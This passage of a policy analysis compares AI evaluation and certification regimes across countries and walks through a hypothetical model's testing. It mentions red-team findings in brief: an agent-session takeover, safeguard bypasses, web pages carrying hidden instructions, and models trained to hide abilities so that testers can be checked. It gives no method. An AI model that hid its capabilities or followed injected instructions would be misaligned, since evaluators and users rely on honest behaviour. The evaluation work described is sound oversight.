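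Some of the people involved want to go further. Staff from CAICT, China's three large telecom operators, Huawei and BSI contributed to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a World Internet Conference report. It recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds set in advance, where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report also reviews public information on how well 24 countries had prepared. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

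### Britain relies on goodwill and skill

The UK's AISI has far more staff than CAISI but no more legal power over developers. It gets access through agreements with individual companies and promises developers made at international summits in 2023 and 2024. It writes its own tests, runs them and tells the developer what it found. It can't delay a release, and it has said since it was founded that it won't declare any model safe.

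Developers act on some of the institutes' findings. In 2025 OpenAI described how CAISI and AISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found a way to take over the agent's session that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

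In these cases the developer's interests match the public's, because OpenAI doesn't want strangers to take over its customers' computers. A finding that a model is too dangerous to sell would be a much harder test of the arrangement. Access can also stop at short notice, as it did when Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models.

AISI's strength is that developers have reasons to want its help. It has skilled testers and can draw on what British intelligence knows about attackers. Korea's institute, with six evaluators, has much less to offer in return for access.

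| Arrangement | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI's agreements | CAISI, sometimes with a company such as Scale | CAISI, with other agencies | The developer |
| US: June 2026 order | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Federal agencies, with a leading role for the NSA | The NSA decides whether a model is "covered"; the developer decides on release |
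| US: the Accord | The developer | The developer; an auditor it hires checks the controls | The developer, under a committee of its board |
| California and New York | The developer | The developer | The developer; the state can penalise it for breaking the law's duties |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer; an independent auditor checks it every year from 2028 | The developer, under the state's law |
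| EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer, guided by the Code of Practice | The developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office can also test | The developer first; the Commission can order changes, withdraw the model or impose a fine |
| China: registration | TC260 | The provider or an organisation it hires; the regulator can also test | The Cyberspace Administration |
| UK: AISI | AISI | AISI | The developer |

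## Which parts of the telecom model could be used for frontier AI?

The telecom system has several separate parts, and a government could adopt some without the rest. Accrediting testers and monitoring products after release suit frontier models fairly well, but pass marks suit them badly. None of the parts will have much effect unless developers have a reason to want a certificate.

### Accrediting testers for one kind of danger

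Accreditation means that readers of a test report don't have to judge the tester themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that accreditation should cover defined categories of work. A firm qualified to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms shouldn't automatically be allowed to assess a model's hacking ability.

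However, a tester can apply a method perfectly and still learn little if nobody has shown that the method measures what it is meant to. Forensic science has had this problem, and reviewers have re-examined its techniques to see what evidence supports them. Tests for dangerous capabilities need similar reviews.

Accreditation would be worth having if applicants had to prove their skill on realistic tasks. Forensic laboratories take proficiency tests, and Kalkar and colleagues propose mixing some into AI evaluators' routine work without identifying them as tests. An accreditation body could also train a model to hide a known ability and see which applicants find it. A firm that found a hidden biological ability but missed a hidden hacking ability would be accredited only for biology.

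### Certifying the developer's safety process

A certificate for a developer's procedures lasts longer than one for a model, and it can cover models that the developer uses only internally. But Brundage and colleagues know of no established precedent for outside assessment of AI companies' risk culture or internal processes. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can confirm that a committee met before each release without learning whether the committee would ever have blocked one.

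The certificate would mean more if the standard named the evaluations a developer must run before a release, and if auditors picked several worrying results and traced what the company did about them. A developer that has delayed a release because of a test can show that its process works. If a developer has never changed a plan because of a test, the auditor should find out whether its models are safe or its process is weak.

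### Fixed tests and pass marks

A fixed test treats every developer the same and lets a regulator act without a long argument, but the science isn't ready for most such tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A phone test fixes both the setup and the scoring. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the institutes' guidance on automated tests, recommends the same scoring for every model but lets testers vary the prompts and settings when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

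A high score is better evidence than a low one. A model that breaks into the test network without cheating clearly has that ability, whereas a model that fails may just have been tested poorly. A fixed test can therefore work as an alarm. A score above a set threshold would trigger deeper tests or stronger safeguards, but a score below it wouldn't clear the model. Someone with legal authority would have to set the threshold and revise it as the tasks became too easy.

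### Deciding which changes need a new test

Without separate rules for updates, a developer that updates its model every two months would have to pay for a full evaluation each time. The FCC's permissive-change rules solve this problem for phones, but they rely on engineers who can predict what a change will affect. Kalkar and colleagues want a fresh assessment of every updated version of a language model. That is the safest rule, but scarce testers would have to spend time on trivial updates.

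A better rule would treat every result as lapsed unless the developer could show why the change couldn't have affected it. Testers could then run a short screening test before deciding how much to repeat. According to UK AISI, France's evaluation institute similarly advises testers with limited resources to start with lightweight tests and go deeper if they find something. The rule would work only if the screening used tasks the developer hadn't seen.

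### Accepting another country's results

Mutual recognition could also reduce the risk of theft in frontier tests, because fewer laboratories would need to handle a model without safeguards. Each additional laboratory that does so is another place from which someone could steal the model.

But rules can diverge even within one country. California adopted its own rules for AI verifiers and auditors in September 2026. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that they could add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Between countries, trust is a further problem because a government may not want to rely on secret tests it can't inspect.

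In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) suggest a narrow set of shared standards with room for local priorities. They compare this to the internet's basic protocols, which connect very different networks without specifying how each one works. For frontier models, countries could accept each other's test reports and apply their own limits. They would first need evidence that their institutes, working separately on the same model, get similar results.

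### Monitoring models and withdrawing certificates

Customers use models in ways testers didn't anticipate, so monitoring after release can find problems that earlier tests missed. But the information this requires is hard to get. Kalkar and colleagues note that much of it is held by the organisations that use AI, and that often nobody collects it. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency couldn't provide it completely or on time, which delayed later audits.

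Monitoring also relies on incidents that have already happened, and the first incident involving a biological weapon could be a catastrophe. Monitoring would work best if the law required companies to keep records and report near misses from the day they release a model.

The threat of losing a certificate gives a developer a reason to fix problems found through monitoring. Testers can lose their status too. A bill introduced in Ohio would let the state revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, which is sensible because AI tests become outdated quickly. However, a certifier may hesitate to withdraw a certificate from a model that thousands of businesses have built on. Withdrawal is practical only if the developer runs the model on its own computers and can move customers to another certified version.

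### One release from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to release Alder, an invented model, in March. The regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that might succeed in more than 30% of attempts at a standard network attack. It assigns the developer a tester accredited for hacking evaluations.

As Kalkar and colleagues recommend, the tester first files a plan listing the tasks, the number of attempts and the access it needs. The developer supplies a copy of Alder without safeguards. The tester spends 400 hours on elicitation and allows up to 100 million tokens per attack. Alder fails all ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), but that is below the limit.

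Meanwhile, a government institute runs secret tests of Alder's biological weapons risk. Alder scores below the institute's level of concern on written questions, and 200 hours of attacks fail to bypass its safeguards. The institute doesn't have time to test whether Alder helps novices in a real laboratory, so it reports insufficient evidence on that point. Kalkar and colleagues treat this as a valid finding, partly so that companies can't improve their results by withholding information.

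| Entry | What Alder's certificate states |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact weights and safeguards, with a command line as the only tool |
| Scope | Network attacks; written biology questions; strength of the biology safeguards |
| Effort | 400 hours on hacking with safeguards off, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt; 200 hours attacking the biology safeguards |
| Results | No success in ten network attacks; biology score below the level of concern; no way found round the safeguards |
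| Not assessed | Practical help in a laboratory; behaviour as an agent in customers' systems |
| Expiry | After six months, or when the weights, tools or safeguards change |

Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a specific service and its intended use. That makes sense for a hiring tool, but an attacker who steals a model decides how to use it. Alder's hacking result therefore describes the model with its safeguards off, and only the safeguard result describes the product customers get.

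In May, the developer adds a web browser to Alder. The weights stay the same, but Alder can now look up attack methods and may read pages that contain hidden instructions. In June, the developer trains the model further on programming.

| Result | After the browser | After the further training |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | Repeat with the browser | Repeat |
| Written biology questions | Stands for Alder without the browser; repeat with it | Repeat |
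| Biology safeguards | Repeat, because web pages offer attackers a new route | Repeat, because training can weaken refusals |
| Certificate for the developer's safety process | Stands | Stands if the developer followed the process |

The March results still apply to the March version, so customers can keep using it during the new tests. The browser change is harder to test. Evaluators agree that they should test whole systems as well as models, but AISI says they haven't settled on the best way to do so.

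With the browser, Alder succeeds in two of ten attacks. Ten attempts are too few to confirm that this 20% success rate is acceptable, because the true rate could be as high as 51%. In such a case, the tester's plan allows exactly 30 more attempts. Alder succeeds in four of these, for a total of six out of 40. The upper limit falls to about 27%, and the browser version passes this test. If the developer could buy extra attempts and stop whenever the total looked good, the browser version might pass by luck.

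The version with further training does worse. The institute bypasses its biology safeguards within a day. The developer has to repair them, and the institute then tests the repair and looks for related weaknesses. In August, an outside researcher finds that the same method works on the March version. The regulator suspends the safeguard part of that version's certificate, and the developer moves its customers to the repaired model. The March hacking result remains valid because the testers obtained it with the safeguards off.

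### Who would insist on a certificate?

Phone makers get their products certified because operators refuse phones that aren't. AI has no equivalent of these operators to refuse uncertified models. California's SB 813 requires the state to start designating independent verification organisations by 2028, but it doesn't require developers to hire one. From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered people from carrying out certain AI audits, but it doesn't create demand for audits either.

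Government procurement has the best record of creating demand for certification. Software vendors have waited a year or more for FIPS 140 certificates because US agencies must buy validated encryption. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during federal procurement. But procurement only influences developers that want the government's business, and even they could sell it a certified version and everyone else an uncertified one.

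Insurers could ask businesses to use certified models, much as AIUC-1 ties insurance for AI agents to an audit. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks instead, which gives businesses a reason to be careful but doesn't give developers a reason to get certified.

Liability law could reward certification directly. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that lets the state select up to five verifiers for a pilot scheme. If someone sues a company whose system they have verified, the company can use the verification as supporting evidence. The scheme is too new to show whether companies value that protection enough to pay for verification. Companies could also get as much protection from a weak certificate as from a strong one.

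Cloud companies come closest to the position of mobile operators, because most developers need their computers. They could refuse to run uncertified models, but they have less reason to do so. A bad phone disrupts the operator's own network, while a model that helps somebody attack a hospital may cause the cloud company no trouble. Some cloud companies, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop models. Cloud companies have no track record of refusal comparable to that of PTCRB's operators.

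A law that controls access to the market would put the strongest pressure on developers. China shows that a government can keep unregistered chatbots off its market, and the EU can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. Most governments ask for less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 involved self-assessment and only 30 allowed for an independent third party. Dubai's financial centre had the most explicit certification system in the sample. It relies on its data protection commissioner's existing power to accredit certifiers, so a government may not need to create a new institution.

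The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would have required a licensed verifier to assess very large developers every six months, going further than Illinois's annual audits.

Procurement is the easiest place to start, because a government can change what it buys without regulating anyone else. But the developers that most need checking may not care about government contracts, so evaluations for dangerous capabilities would need a legal requirement to cover every developer.

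### Certifying the company and the model together

Faveri and colleagues propose joint certification, in which an assessor examines both how a company manages AI and how its product performs. The company would get two certificates based on one standard. They expect this to help companies meet rules such as the EU's, and they want governments to favour certified systems when buying AI. Google's charitable arm funded their work.

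The two certificates would make up for each other's weaknesses. In the Alder example, the process certificate stayed valid through both changes while most of the test results lapsed, but only the test results covered hacking. NESAS already combines the two approaches for mobile network equipment.

The product half of the telecom model isn't ready to be used for frontier models. Faveri and colleagues draw on NanoDefine, a European project that helped build verification methods into standards for nanomaterials. But particle size is a physical property, so a laboratory doesn't have to elicit it the way an evaluator has to elicit a model's capabilities. MLCommons, which is working with ISO on AI risk, has been asking for views on how benchmarks fit into companies' management systems. A single international standard might not satisfy the EU either, since the Commission wanted its own management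 standard instead of ISO/IEC 42001.

A joint scheme could also let a company use a good process certificate to sell a model whose tests had lapsed. To prevent this, the certifier should publish the two certificates separately, with different expiry dates. It should also suspend the process certificate if the company releases a model without the required tests.

### What the safety institutes have given to standards

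The 2024 policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed that the institutes use their testing experience to help write formal standards. Institutes in like-minded countries could agree on methods and later submit them to SC 42. They could also advise their national standards bodies, which often lack deep AI expertise and may rely too heavily on industry for it. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, but the institutes don't depend on that income and can publish their work free of charge.

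Two years on, the institutes' network has produced guidance but no international standard, and NIST's draft on testing was still an outline in July 2026. The brief also raised the possibility of institutes negotiating with a Chinese counterpart, perhaps on how to respond to incidents, but China is not among the network's ten members.

Singapore has gone furthest with the formal route. In April 2026 it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which will cover benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI (IMDA and EnterpriseSG, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). The proposal builds on IMDA's testing toolkit and its starter kit for language-model applications. *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, lists it as an early-stage technical specification. The standard should make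 ordinary safety tests easier to compare, but it draws on tests of business applications rather than measurements of how well a model attacks a network.

The institutes know more about frontier testing than almost anyone on a standards committee. However, they have the most reason not to publish their best tests, and many have no mandate to write standards. The brief acknowledged that the British institute, for example, would need a new or wider mandate. The institutes could help most by sharing procedures, such as how to record elicitation effort or check an automated judge. This fits the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi recommend.

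### When a certificate misleads

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and could try another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Investors relied on these ratings, many of which understated the risk of the underlying mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues expect the same problem if AI developers choose and pay their own testers. They propose a compulsory common fund whose independent administrator would assign the tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

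Testing can make an evaluator dependent on a developer even without a fee. METR's investigation of an OpenAI security incident used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the access for free, and METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR may have been entirely rigorous, but few non-profits could pay that much each time they investigated a developer.

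An honestly run test can mislead too, if it covers too little. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but it appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) by CDT, a civil liberties group. CDT warns that a badly designed system of assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. A certificate can leave people worse off than no certificate if it leads customers to stop asking questions or a regulator to focus on other things.

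Kalkar and colleagues would require every evaluation to come with a public statement of what the tester examined, the overall result and its limits. A hospital's security team might notice from this statement that Alder's certificate doesn't cover how Alder behaves as an agent. Most people would see only a logo, so a certifier should probably not offer a logo for tests of dangerous capabilities.

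Courts would need the same caution if they followed Connecticut and accepted verification as evidence in a company's favour. If Alder helped a novice grow a pathogen, a certificate that lists practical laboratory help as "not assessed" shouldn't count in the developer's favour.
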